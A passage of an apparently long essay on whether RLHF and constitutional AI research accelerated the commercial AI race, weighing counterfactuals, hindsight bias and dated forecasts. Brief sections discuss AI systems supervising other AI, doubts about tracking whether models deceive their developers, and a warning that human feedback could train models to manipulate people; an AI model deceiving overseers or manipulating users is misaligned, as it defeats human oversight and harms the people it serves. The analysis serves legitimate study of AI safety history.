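Hindsight probably makes this mistake easier, because people looking back tend to settle on a single cause. RLHF has a name, a founding paper, inventors who worried about AI, and a link to ChatGPT that OpenAI announced. Supervised fine-tuning is much less interesting, and a free text box on a web page hardly seems like a cause. Yet the public ignored text-davinci-002, which had been available to programmers for months before ChatGPT appeared.

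ChatGPT's release changed several things at once, combining free access, a chat window, dialogue training, and RLHF. One commenter thought the free chat window explained most of the excitement, and that a version using imitation and clever prompts instead of RLHF would have impressed journalists and investors just as much. Another, who had been using GPT-3 heavily for a month, thought the two interfaces were about equally convenient and was struck by how much longer ChatGPT kept track of a conversation. One release can't settle their disagreement, because nobody offered the public the same model in the same free chat window without RLHF. Free chatbots trained on dialogue already existed, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI, but they ran on different models.

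### "Someone would have done it"

Christiano's other defence, which he made in the comments, is that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He argued that it was worth doing before then, as his team did, so that researchers could move on to harder problems.

Hindsight makes it easier to believe that chatbots would have arrived without RLHF research. Chatbots are now so common that it is hard to picture 2023 without them, an example of what Fischhoff called creeping determinism. Anyone defending RLHF research on these grounds therefore needs evidence, preferably from before ChatGPT, that a replacement was already on its way.

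Other groups were working on instruction-following models at about the same time as InstructGPT. Google had LaMDA by early 2022 and later built Bard, its response to ChatGPT, on it. Anthropic had its own assistant, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose not to release it first. So by 2022 both companies had something like a chatbot and mainly lacked a decision to release it.

The evidence that someone else would have developed RLHF is weaker. Sparrow came from Irving, who, like Anthropic's founders, had worked at OpenAI. Habryka asked for an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's, and nobody in the exchange named one. Christiano pointed to Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano thought he would obviously have developed RLHF or something equally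 good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped the work if people had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Both men knew Schulman, but neither reported that anyone had made this argument to him, so they were predicting how he would have responded.

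The answer therefore depends on who we imagine staying out. If Christiano alone had stayed out, Irving would probably have gone ahead after a short delay. If every safety-minded researcher had, RLHF might not have appeared for some time, though developers could still have made chatbots with supervised fine-tuning. Ngo calls what happened a "colossal coordination failure", because the people most likely to have done the work instead were alignment researchers who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it. Each of them may have been right, but RLHF might have come later if they had all held back.

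Christiano estimates that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He guesses that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. His estimate could be correct even if safety researchers as a group had a much larger effect.

There is little evidence from people who withheld ideas. Ngo says that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) over a year before it became common, and did not publicise it widely. Jan Kulveit, who works with an AI safety group in Prague, says in a comment on Ngo's history that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, including giving them somewhere to write down their thoughts, and published none of them. Others later used both ideas. But people tend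 to hear about withheld ideas that somebody else also found.

### What GPT-4 would have done

Christiano claims that GPT-4's release would have surprised the public even without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT brought the public's surprise forward by at most 15 weeks. It would have brought AGI forward by less, since some AI research didn't depend on the public's reaction.

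But he may be wrong about GPT-4. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to paying programmers, as it had with GPT-3.5, and the public might not have noticed that either. The claim that a surprise was coming anyway assumes that somebody would have released a good chatbot to the public, which is what is in dispute.

Christiano also argued that a later catch-up would have cancelled most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first but catch up more abruptly when they realise their mistake. Researchers call the potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang.

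Ngo thinks overhang arguments are too easy to make. Work takes time, he points out, so starting earlier normally means getting further. An overhang argument has to assume that something else will limit progress later, but safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up one input after another, including algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI. That leaves few inputs that could limit progress. This is a good objection to using overhangs as a general excuse, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about RLHF. He had a specific kind of catch-up in mind, in which companies would add RLHF to models they already had. They could probably have done that quickly, because fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining.

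### Was the race inevitable?

Hao and Ngo disagree about whether the industry-wide race was inevitable. Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI justified building ever larger models by assuming that AGI was coming whatever the company did, so it had to build such models to prepare. She thinks that assumption was false, and that the race came from an unusual combination of OpenAI's billionaire founders, its ideology, and Sam Altman's ambition, connections and talent for raising money.

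In *What just happened?*, Ngo replies that computing keeps getting cheaper, but this addresses only part of her argument. The passage he quotes is mainly about the enormous cost of OpenAI's models and the race they set off. Falling costs would eventually have let somebody else build a large language model, but they don't show that somebody would have built one by 2020 or that a race would have followed.

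If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of ten in a little over eight years. A training run that only a very well-funded company could afford in 2020 would then be affordable in about 2028 to a company with a tenth of the money. Falling prices therefore make such models very likely in the long run, but they leave a lot of room for particular people to change when the models arrive. Google could have afforded such a run in 2020, but money had never been its obstacle.

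Hindsight can make either author's view seem more convincing. Ngo's readers know that prices fell and that many companies now have large models, which can make both outcomes seem inevitable. Hao's readers know the story of OpenAI in detail, and a detailed story makes each person in it seem indispensable. Her "could only ever" covers every way events could have gone, and a history of one company can't establish that. It would be more defensible to say that nobody else was on course to do the same thing at the same time.

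Some evidence supports that version, though it concerns scaling more than RLHF. According to *What just happened?*, the only people Ngo recalls working on language at DeepMind in 2018 and 2019 were training characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions. Hassabis believed that language had limited value without experience of the real world. Mallaby writes that Irving, who had seen OpenAI's much larger unreleased models, "tipped the balance" when he arrived. In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. But GPT-3 came out that same year and would have been hard for DeepMind to ignore, so Irving may have brought its language models forward by months, but probably not by many years.

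### Neither credit nor blame

If RLHF was replaceable, its inventors don't deserve much blame for the race, but they may not deserve much credit for its benefits either. One commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have done RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, it made things worse by speeding up AI.

Christiano argued that doing something sooner or better matters even if others would eventually have done it, and he thought most scientific work has that kind of effect. He also argued that if RLHF research did speed up AI, that harm has to be weighed against its benefits before anyone can say it made things worse.

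The first reply can support either side, because if doing something sooner counts as a benefit, it can also count as a harm. A commenter on Ngo's history complained of "accounting fraud" among people who count their good effects as real and their bad effects as inevitable. Habryka made a similar complaint, recalling that researchers had argued RLHF was worth doing because otherwise it might not happen. That is hard to reconcile with the later defence that it was bound to happen.

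Whether it is fraud to claim that RLHF research had a large benefit and a small harm depends on when RLHF would otherwise have been developed and when chatbots became valuable. Suppose safety researchers develop RLHF in 2019, and without them a product team would have developed it in 2023, a few months after chatbots became valuable. The researchers can start on harder problems four years earlier, but their work speeds up the race by only a few months, because nobody could have made much money from RLHF before chatbots became valuable. On those dates the two claims are consistent. If the product team would have taken until 2026, the harm is much larger.

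The answer also depends on whether the researchers used their early start. Christiano admits that much of it was wasted. The more ambitious methods he wanted to build on RLHF, such as debate, mostly did not work well on GPT-3. To become interesting, they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, which he calls his big miscalculation. He finds this the most compelling argument that the work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came.

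That weakens the case for doing RLHF early, whatever its effect on the race. The early work may still have had benefits, because Christiano also claims that people learned how to turn alignment ideas into working systems. But a defender who says the race would have happened anyway should also ask how much of that practical knowledge product teams would have gained by themselves.

### What is left after correcting for hindsight

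The two men's figures can be combined into estimates for RLHF itself. Habryka said RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano never gave a share, but he thought supervised fine-tuning would have done nearly as well, so the table uses an illustrative 10% for him.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI comes because of ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
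| RLHF's share of that effect | 10% (illustrative) | at least 50% |
| How much sooner AGI comes because of RLHF | about 1 to 3 days | at least 4 to 8 weeks |

The evidence bears most directly on the middle row. Habryka put the share at half or more mainly because he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which was a mistake. The comparison of 002 and 003 points to a smaller share. But he also argued that RLHF made ChatGPT fit to release by preventing the worst answers. That argument has never been properly tested, so we can't confidently put the share as low as 10%. If the share is a quarter, the full range of estimates for ChatGPT implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by between two days and four weeks.

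That range assumes that nobody else would have developed RLHF in time for a ChatGPT release in late 2022, so accounting for replaceability can only lower it. Habryka's worry about the number of competitors suggests a higher estimate. If ChatGPT made Google and Microsoft lasting rivals, and would not have come out without RLHF, then a few weeks greatly understates RLHF's effect.

Correcting for hindsight can push the estimate in either direction. Hindsight leads critics to overstate RLHF's share because the best-known ingredient seems decisive, and it leads defenders to understate the effect of everything that went into ChatGPT because chatbots seem to have been about to arrive anyway. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. The claim that RLHF contributed to the race still holds after correcting for both. There is very little support for the claim that the race wouldn't have happened without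 RLHF, and claiming that it made no difference requires more confidence about what other people would have done than anyone in this argument can justify.

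## Does the charge fit constitutional AI?

Constitutional AI is less likely than RLHF to have caused the race because it came later. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) came out on 15 December, 15 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't have set off a race that began with ChatGPT's success. Critics can still claim that AI feedback made later training cheaper or better, and so sped up the race. Whether that is true depends partly on how much human feedback the method replaced.

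### Critique, revision and an AI judge

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it will help with almost anything. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the researchers invented the advice). The researchers then tell the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it strongly advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

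The researchers had the model do this four times for each of 182,831 prompts meant to draw out bad answers, picking one of 16 written principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. This first stage is supervised fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples.

The second stage was RLHF, except that a separate language model judged the answers to harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of these prompts, and the other model chose between them according to a principle, such as picking the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers added these choices to 135,296 comparisons in which people had judged helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

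So the method still used human feedback. People judged which answers were helpful, and the assistant that criticised itself had learned to follow instructions through RLHF. AI feedback replaced human feedback only in judging harm. Bai and colleagues expected that AI feedback could eventually teach helpfulness too, but left that for later work.

### What the first experiments found

Paid raters talked with pairs of models and chose the better answer. They found the models trained on AI feedback much less harmful than the RLHF models and only slightly less helpful. The new models usually explained their objections to sensitive questions, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, had often given a stock refusal.

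The comparison favoured the new method, though. When Anthropic collected human judgements for training the RLHF model, it asked workers to pick the less harmful answer, which rewarded refusals. For the new tests, it told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The RLHF model was therefore trained on one standard and tested on another, which Bai and colleagues say probably lowered its scores. Some of the gain may have come from the better standard, which human judges could also have applied.

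Too much training also made some models overly harsh, or made them tell people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Cheaper, better or both?

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) was a fairer test. It compared models trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and models trained on human feedback against the same supervised model.

| What people judged | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
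|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

AI feedback and human feedback worked about equally well on summaries and helpful answers, and raters who compared the two models directly split almost evenly. Combining both kinds of feedback gave no improvement over human feedback alone. Both models wrote longer answers than the supervised model, which may have raised their ratings, but that would affect the two about equally.

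AI feedback did much better on harmlessness, cutting the share of harmful answers from 24% to 12%. That matters for the race if RLHF's main commercial value was in preventing the worst answers, as some people in the argument with Christiano suspected. But a model can also score well on harmlessness by refusing to answer, so a high score doesn't prove customers would like it.

For ordinary helpfulness, then, any effect on the race must have come through cost or speed. The cost saving was probably a minor part of that effect. If a person took ten minutes over each of the 182,831 comparisons in the constitutional AI paper and earned $20 an hour, the whole set would cost about $610,000. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3, Anthropic's leading model in early 2024, at between $30 million and $300 million, according to Billy Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can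 Be a Winning Strategy* (2024). Human judgements would have added at most about 2% to that. The saving may have grown since, because specialists cost far more than $20 an hour and companies now collect many more comparisons.

Time probably mattered more. Those comparisons would take about 190 people a month, and the company would have to redo much of the work whenever it changed its mind about what counted as a good answer. With an AI judge, it can rewrite the principle and run the comparisons again. Bai and colleagues listed faster iteration among their reasons for developing the method. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes AI feedback as a way to speed up experiments.

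The book also describes a newer use of AI feedback, in which AI judges score answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. This lets developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a legal memo. If rubrics work well, AI feedback has made it possible to train models on more kinds of work, which would be a bigger contribution to the race than saving money on human raters.

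Other recent evidence is less helpful than it looks. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI feedback can equal or beat human feedback, but it relies on earlier experiments, so it adds no new test. A review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) agrees that AI feedback scales much more cheaply and warns that such feedback passes on the judge's biases and overconfidence. It also covers training on externally checkable rewards, which needs neither human nor AI judges, so any progress from that training is not due to constitutional AI.

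The evidence on the leading models comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Anthropic says constitutional training can make a model both more helpful and more harmless than RLHF does. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's models read a constitution and keep it in mind in every training task (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His statement shows that Anthropic still uses written principles, but not how much worse Claude would be without them. To find out, a company would have to train the same model with and without the principles, and it would have little commercial reason to publish the result.

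Even if AI feedback mattered a great deal, the 2022 paper doesn't deserve all the credit. Bai and colleagues cite three earlier papers on models that criticise their own work or learn from written criticism, and call those methods very similar to the first stage of constitutional AI. So somebody else would probably have developed a similar method soon. But Leike co-wrote one of the three papers, and Ethan Perez, who also worked on constitutional AI, co-wrote another. As with RLHF, the people most likely to have developed it instead were other safety researchers.

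### How separate events become one story

The sentence "safety techniques caused the race" covers events that happened in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues publish their RLHF paper |
| Early 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training an early Claude, by its own account |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
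| 15 December 2022 | Anthropic publishes constitutional AI |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude |

Someone looking back from 2026 can easily overlook a gap of 15 days. Amodei's name is on both the 2017 and 2022 papers, both methods train chatbots, and both are described as safety work. Once a person knows that a race followed, these similarities make it easy to treat the two methods as one cause, especially under a label like "safety techniques", so the method that came after the race started seems to have helped start it.

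Defenders can misuse the dates too. The constitutional AI paper came too late to have started the race, but Anthropic could still have sped it up. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, nearly two years before the paper, and seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them. He told Fortune (2023) that the founders believed in scaling models up but thought scaling alone would not give models the right values. They had already trained an assistant with RLHF, and they would have built large models even without constitutional AI.

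By mid-2024, according to Perrigo, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, employed about 500 people, and sold a model that was by some measures the best available. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT attracted $10 billion of investment to the whole field. The two figures can't be added, because much of Anthropic's money came after ChatGPT and some of it might otherwise have gone to rivals. But they suggest that founding Anthropic sped up the race far more than saving some of the cost of human raters did.

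The method is not completely separate from the company. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, a method that made Claude safer also helped pay for the next Claude. An objection to that is an objection to the company's strategy, and the relevant evidence would be its fundraising, its releases and its rivals' reactions.

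### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best defence against the charge that it started the race is that it chose not to release Claude before ChatGPT. Perrigo writes that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, but that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it and kept it for internal safety testing. ChatGPT came out about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

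He was more definite on a podcast in 2026, saying that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race and that "probably the world gained a few months", according to NDTV. He added that the decision was commercially very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

A few months is plausible only as an upper limit. That estimate depends on the public reacting to a chatbot from an unknown company of about 50 people as it did to ChatGPT. Rivals might also have heard that the withheld chatbot was good and sped up their own work. Amodei has a reason to prefer a generous estimate.

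Confirmation from someone without a stake is hard to find. Perrigo interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, and his article discloses that TIME's owner runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for the decision in *What just happened?*, which is some evidence because he is one of the company's harsher critics and worked at OpenAI at the time. But he doesn't explain how he knows, and he may have accepted the public account.

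The model's existence is easier to believe than Amodei's stated reason for holding it back. Anthropic released Claude less than four months after ChatGPT, so an earlier version in 2022 would not be surprising. But hindsight could have led him by 2024 to remember a mild worry from 2022 as a clear fear of an arms race. A dated message or meeting minutes would settle what his motive was. If his memory is accurate, at least one person saw a danger before ChatGPT, but it was the danger of releasing a chatbot, not of publishing a training method.

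### Oversight that also sells

Ngo's main complaint about constitutional AI is that it took the place of work on principled methods for people to verify what AI systems do. Researchers had justified RLHF as a step towards better supervision methods such as debate, but Ngo argues that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to the AI systems themselves. Constitutional AI came first, and in later papers models wrote tests for other models and helped search for their faults. His impression is that Anthropic now relies on AI help too haphazardly to track whether its models are deceiving it, but he offers no evidence from inside the company.

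Bai and colleagues partly anticipated Ngo's criticism in their 2022 paper. They warned that less human feedback could lead developers to release models with unforeseen failures, and that AI supervision may work only if the supervisor keeps up with the system it supervises and stays aligned. Their experiments don't show that either condition can hold. The AI judge had to recognise bad answers to requests like the one about the wifi, which any adult could do. Ngo is therefore right that the paper did not solve the harder problem, though Bai and colleagues presented their work as a test of an extreme case. His criticism doesn't depend on whether the method accelerated capabilities.

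The complaint about oversight and the complaint about the race both apply to grading work that nobody can easily check. Ngo expects this kind of grading to be the next big obstacle to more capable AI. He thinks safety researchers will produce graders good enough to train today's models but not good enough to supervise much stronger ones. AI judges that score work against rubrics look like an early example.

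Marks, whose team at Anthropic works on this kind of supervision, replied that it is "basically inevitable" that progress on alignment will speed up commercialisation. Many of the faults that customers notice in AI products are alignment faults, and he thinks methods that solve deeper problems will probably fix those too. So he thinks evidence that alignment work sped up capabilities falls far short of showing that the work was a mistake. He adds in a footnote that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are and only secondarily on alignment, which suggests that the effect is real but limited.

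He compares this work to that of engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that their army will also fight better. Ngo liked the comparison but turned it into a criticism. He imagined a movement to prevent the First World War whose leaders went to work on accurate weapons, attracted huge investment in them, and still called it peace work. He argued that such a movement could no longer tell its sincere members from those who were rationalising.

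Marks has an obvious stake. He says he would generally be happy for every AI company to read his research, which he takes as a sign that he isn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic win. But he also admits, against his own interest, that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more commercially valuable and colleagues who care about the commercial race might object.

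Marks wants the count of benefits to include the fact that today's models mostly refrain from harm they could do. Ngo answers that such a count would require judging counterfactuals that nobody can judge reliably. He agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck. He also distrusts the step from "things are going well" to "our strategy is good", which is outcome bias in the researchers' favour.

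The word "inevitable" deserves caution here, as elsewhere in the dispute, because Marks wrote it in 2026, after safety methods had gone into products used by millions. Other safety methods, such as iterated amplification and debate, gave companies little to sell. A more defensible claim is that a safety method that works on current models will probably make them better products. Researchers who accept this can still be surprised by how much a method speeds up the race, but they shouldn't be surprised that it helps companies sell AI.

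## Does the record of the time show that it should have been predicted?

To test the claim that researchers should have predicted the race, people can read what those researchers wrote before it happened. A paper from 2017 can't contain anything researchers learned in 2022. The documents are incomplete, and readers now will tend to notice the passages that fit what happened, but the wording doesn't change over the years as memories do.

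There are three predictions to look for in the record: that RLHF would work well, that companies would make money from it, and that it would set off a race. Someone who predicted that RLHF would work well did not necessarily predict a race.

### What the researchers put in their papers

Much of the 2017 paper is about reducing the human effort that training requires. Christiano and his co-authors reported that people had to judge less than 1% of what the simulated agents did, and that about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a new trick, such as a backflip. They argued that this made human feedback practical for the best reinforcement learning systems of the day, and hoped that learning from people's preferences would eventually be no harder than learning from a programmed score. So they foresaw that the method would be useful, but they published nothing about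 chatbots. The paper also gave neither OpenAI nor DeepMind a lead over the other, because researchers from both worked on it.

In 2019 Amodei came close to describing a chatbot. He told Hao, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", according to a passage of her *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*. He wanted the model to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so he was describing a research tool. Hao published the remark years later, but she was reporting an interview and has no obvious reason to have altered it.

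OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarisation came closer to products. The team wrote that the method could work for any task in which people can compare results, and listed dialogue as the first example. They also called the method expensive. Training their larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (320 days of work for one specialised chip), and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid labour. They also warned that someone could use human feedback to train a model to manipulate people. A careful reader in 2020 could have expected better chatbots, at a price that only well-funded companies would pay.

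In early 2022, the InstructGPT team reported that applying RLHF to their largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. They concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, spending money on fine-tuning existing models was more cost-effective than training bigger ones. OpenAI had already made these models the default in its paid service for programmers, so seeing that RLHF mattered commercially no longer took foresight. But a reader who took the team's advice about cost literally would have expected companies to spend less on scaling, and they spent more.

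The papers therefore support different verdicts for different dates. RLHF's usefulness was foreseeable in 2017, and chatbots were named as an application in 2020. The commercial value of RLHF was public knowledge ten months before ChatGPT, but none of the three RLHF papers predicts a race.

### Predictions of a race

Other people had predicted races among AI developers long before 2017. A commenter on *What just happened?* listed early work by Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas influenced the safety community. The list includes a 2009 paper on arms control, written with Stuart Armstrong, that discusses why competing developers might neglect safety. It also includes *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman model teams that trade safety for speed. So safety researchers in 2017 could not reasonably say that nobody had thought of a race.

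But a general fear of races gives little guidance about particular projects, because it counts to some degree against anything that advances AI, including the transformer, better chips and good textbooks. To show that the RLHF researchers should have stopped, a critic needs evidence that their project was unusually likely to start a race between companies. The older papers on races don't provide this evidence, because they are about competition in general.

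Ngo names a few discussions from before ChatGPT that came closer, though they were about OpenAI as a company. One is the blogger Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI's founding in 2015, in which he worried that if OpenAI shared its discoveries freely, the least careful people in the world would set the pace. He was right to worry about the pace, but OpenAI became much less open over the following years, and the race took off after it released a product whose inner workings it kept secret. Someone following his advice might have told OpenAI to publish less, which would not have prevented ChatGPT.

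Ngo also thinks that somebody should have been making the points in his history five to ten years earlier. A commenter asked how much those points differed from a position Eliezer Yudkowsky had written down in November 2017, apparently in a document he did not publish at the time. Yudkowsky is a founder of the field and one of its most pessimistic members. After a quick look, Ngo answered that they were not that dissimilar. If that is right, at least one person saw the general pattern early. It would matter a great deal who else had read the document, since those who hadn't could not be expected to act on it.

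### Christiano's forecasts in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021, Christiano said on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research that AI did not yet change very much about how people got things done. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would do most of what people do, much faster, and take over most jobs. He gave about a 25% chance of this within twenty years and about 50% within forty.

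Those numbers affect how the RLHF work would have looked to him. Somebody who thinks there is an even chance that the big change is forty years away will regard a speed-up of a few weeks as minor, and may think that early research has decades to become useful. He did expect faster progress later on, guessing that only one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. These forecasts are about AI as a whole, so they can't show whether he expected a particular product to set off a boom.

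A year later, on 11 December 2022, Christiano had a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. ChatGPT had been out for eleven days, and Microsoft's and Google's announcements were two months away. Alfour gave an "AGI race to the bottom" as one of his main reasons for pessimism. He described the race as already under way, so he can hardly have thought that ChatGPT started it.

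Christiano asked whether Alfour expected too little spending on alignment or an unwillingness to slow down when necessary. Christiano expected companies to devote 5% to 50% of their total investment to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano thought concern about the risks would delay development by three to six months if they looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in what he called his "median doomy case".

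A dated forecast is only useful as evidence if people agree on what would make it true, and the two men saw immediately that time might not settle theirs. Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at the spending and say "that's not real alignment", and Alfour agreed. RLHF is the obvious example, since Christiano's figure is easy to reach if companies' spending on it counts as alignment, but Alfour's may be closer if it counts as product development.

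### What people did not write down

The record of the time omits much of what people at some companies thought, because they were unwilling to write it down. A commenter on *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company monitored everything employees said in public, partly to avoid controversy, and that managers guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The commenter says it took months of internal lobbying before staff could acknowledge the risk more freely, and that the resistance came from middle managers. If this memory is accurate, a historian relying on DeepMind's public statements from those years would underestimate how worried some employees were.

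Ngo looked for criticism of OpenAI that Christiano had published while he worked there and found only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo counts this against Christiano, but grants that most people don't criticise their employers in public and that he did no better himself. The silence is ambiguous evidence of whether Christiano saw a race coming, since an employee would probably have said nothing either way.

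The record also covers some people much better than others. Christiano wrote more about his reasoning than almost anyone else in the field, and Ngo thanks him for this because it makes it possible to trace what went wrong. People who influenced events in less visible ways are harder to hold to account. Amodei published little about his views in those years, and Shulman set his out only later. Critics will therefore find more to object to in Christiano's work than in theirs, whoever had the better judgement. Ngo worked at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT, the decision that mattered most, but he says he doesn't remember well whether or how the team justified the release in terms of safety.

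One commenter proposed a way for people to prove foresight without spreading a dangerous idea. They could publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a text, and reveal the text once others had found the idea independently. Anyone could then confirm that the text produces the string, so the text must have existed when the string appeared. Another commenter had considered this and decided it wasn't worth the effort, because a convincing version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A person could also publish fifty hashes and reveal only the two that turned out well, so readers would need to see the other forty-eight.

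### Warnings people remember giving

Habryka's remembered warnings are the closest thing to a prediction about RLHF itself. He wrote in early 2023 that he had spent the previous two years telling people that RLHF was pushing on "commercialization bottlenecks", meaning obstacles that kept companies from selling their models. He recalled that Christiano had thought RLHF quite unlikely to have as large an effect as it did, mainly because people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it if it were so valuable commercially. Habryka added that he might be misremembering, and that some of the discussion had taken place online, so it might be worth checking their old comments.

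Those old comments would be much better evidence than his summary of them, but he suggested looking them up without quoting any. In the experiments on Nixon's trips, people's memories of their own predictions moved towards what had happened, and someone else's side of an argument is probably no easier to recall. Still, his account has some value because he remembers a specific disagreement with specific reasons on each side, which is harder to invent unconsciously than a vague sense of having been worried.

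Even if Habryka remembers everything correctly, his arguments came too late to show that anyone should have foreseen the problem in 2017. Two years before early 2023 is early 2021, when Christiano was leaving OpenAI or had just left. By then Christiano's team had published the summarisation paper and some of its members were applying RLHF to products. Habryka's arguments are more relevant to the people who trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT, if those people heard them.

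If Habryka is right about it, the argument he attributes to Christiano was a prediction that failed. It resembles the economist's reasoning that a banknote on the pavement can't be real, because somebody would have taken it. That reasoning is sensible when many people have looked at the pavement. But Christiano has also said that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to dismissed human feedback as impractical, and that he thought they were wrong. He therefore had grounds to suspect that this dismissal was also leading them to overlook its commercial value.

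In his reply, Christiano repeated that somebody else would have done RLHF, and added that if the method had gone unused, it would most likely have been because cruder alternatives worked just as well. He did admit to underestimating how large models had to be before debate worked, but that was a mistake about how soon the work would help safety, and it doesn't show what he had expected about sales.

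Other people's recollections are similar. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team commented on Ngo's history that he had argued at the time against the safety case for WebGPT, that models able to look things up would be more honest. He had also argued against the idea that faster progress now would make for a safer transition later. After reading the history, he mainly concluded that he had been right about all this. Another commenter wrote that outsiders with a more economic outlook had foreseen much of the same, and had used RLHF as a key example. Neither commenter cited anything dated, though it should be possible to find some of what the outsiders wrote.

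### Why the misses count

If Habryka's messages from 2021 turned up and matched his memory, they would show that he predicted the commercial effect of RLHF. But to know whether others should have listened to him, we would also need to know what else he had warned about.

In a hypothetical set of 40 safety projects, four later speed up AI noticeably. One critic warns about six of the 40 and another warns about 32, and both warn about RLHF.

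| | Selective critic | Constant critic |
|---|---|---|
| Projects warned about | 6 | 32 |
| Warnings that came true | 3 | 4 |
| Harmful projects missed | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 50% | 12.5% |

Four of the 40 projects were harmful, so a researcher who knew nothing else would have put the risk of any project at 10%. The constant critic's warning should raise that to only 12.5%, which is hardly a reason to change plans, while the selective critic's warning should raise it to 50%. If people remember only the successful warnings, the constant critic looks better, because he caught all four harmful projects. But it would have been reasonable for a researcher to ignore him in 2020, even though he was right about RLHF.

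Nobody has compiled such a count for the people in this dispute, but parts of one are available. The OpenAI researcher who thought he had been right about WebGPT also reported a doubtful case. He had pushed hard for EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, and is now unsure whether this made any difference or whether he would do it again. Including this case made his other claims more credible.

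In 2019 Leike argued in a talk to DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away. According to *What just happened?*, he and Amodei were right that progress would be faster than almost anyone thought but wrong about the date, since both expected AGI to exist by now. Leike's forecast was still closer to what happened over the following years than the views of most of their colleagues, who expected little from scaling. If strong foresight about language models creates a duty to be careful with them, that duty fell most heavily on Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-3.

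Christiano has a mixed record as well. Ngo credits him with predicting in 2018 that AI would advance gradually, and thinks events have supported him over Yudkowsky, who expected a more sudden jump. But Christiano also made the hundredfold error about debate. Most of the odds he gave Filan can't be scored for years, since the first deadline is the end of 2031.

Habryka made one forecast in early 2023 that people at Microsoft could in principle check. After Bing's chatbot misbehaved, he predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it, because no other method would be adequate. We would learn more about his judgement from a few dozen such predictions, recorded when he made them, than from remembered conversations.

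### Two corrections in August 2026

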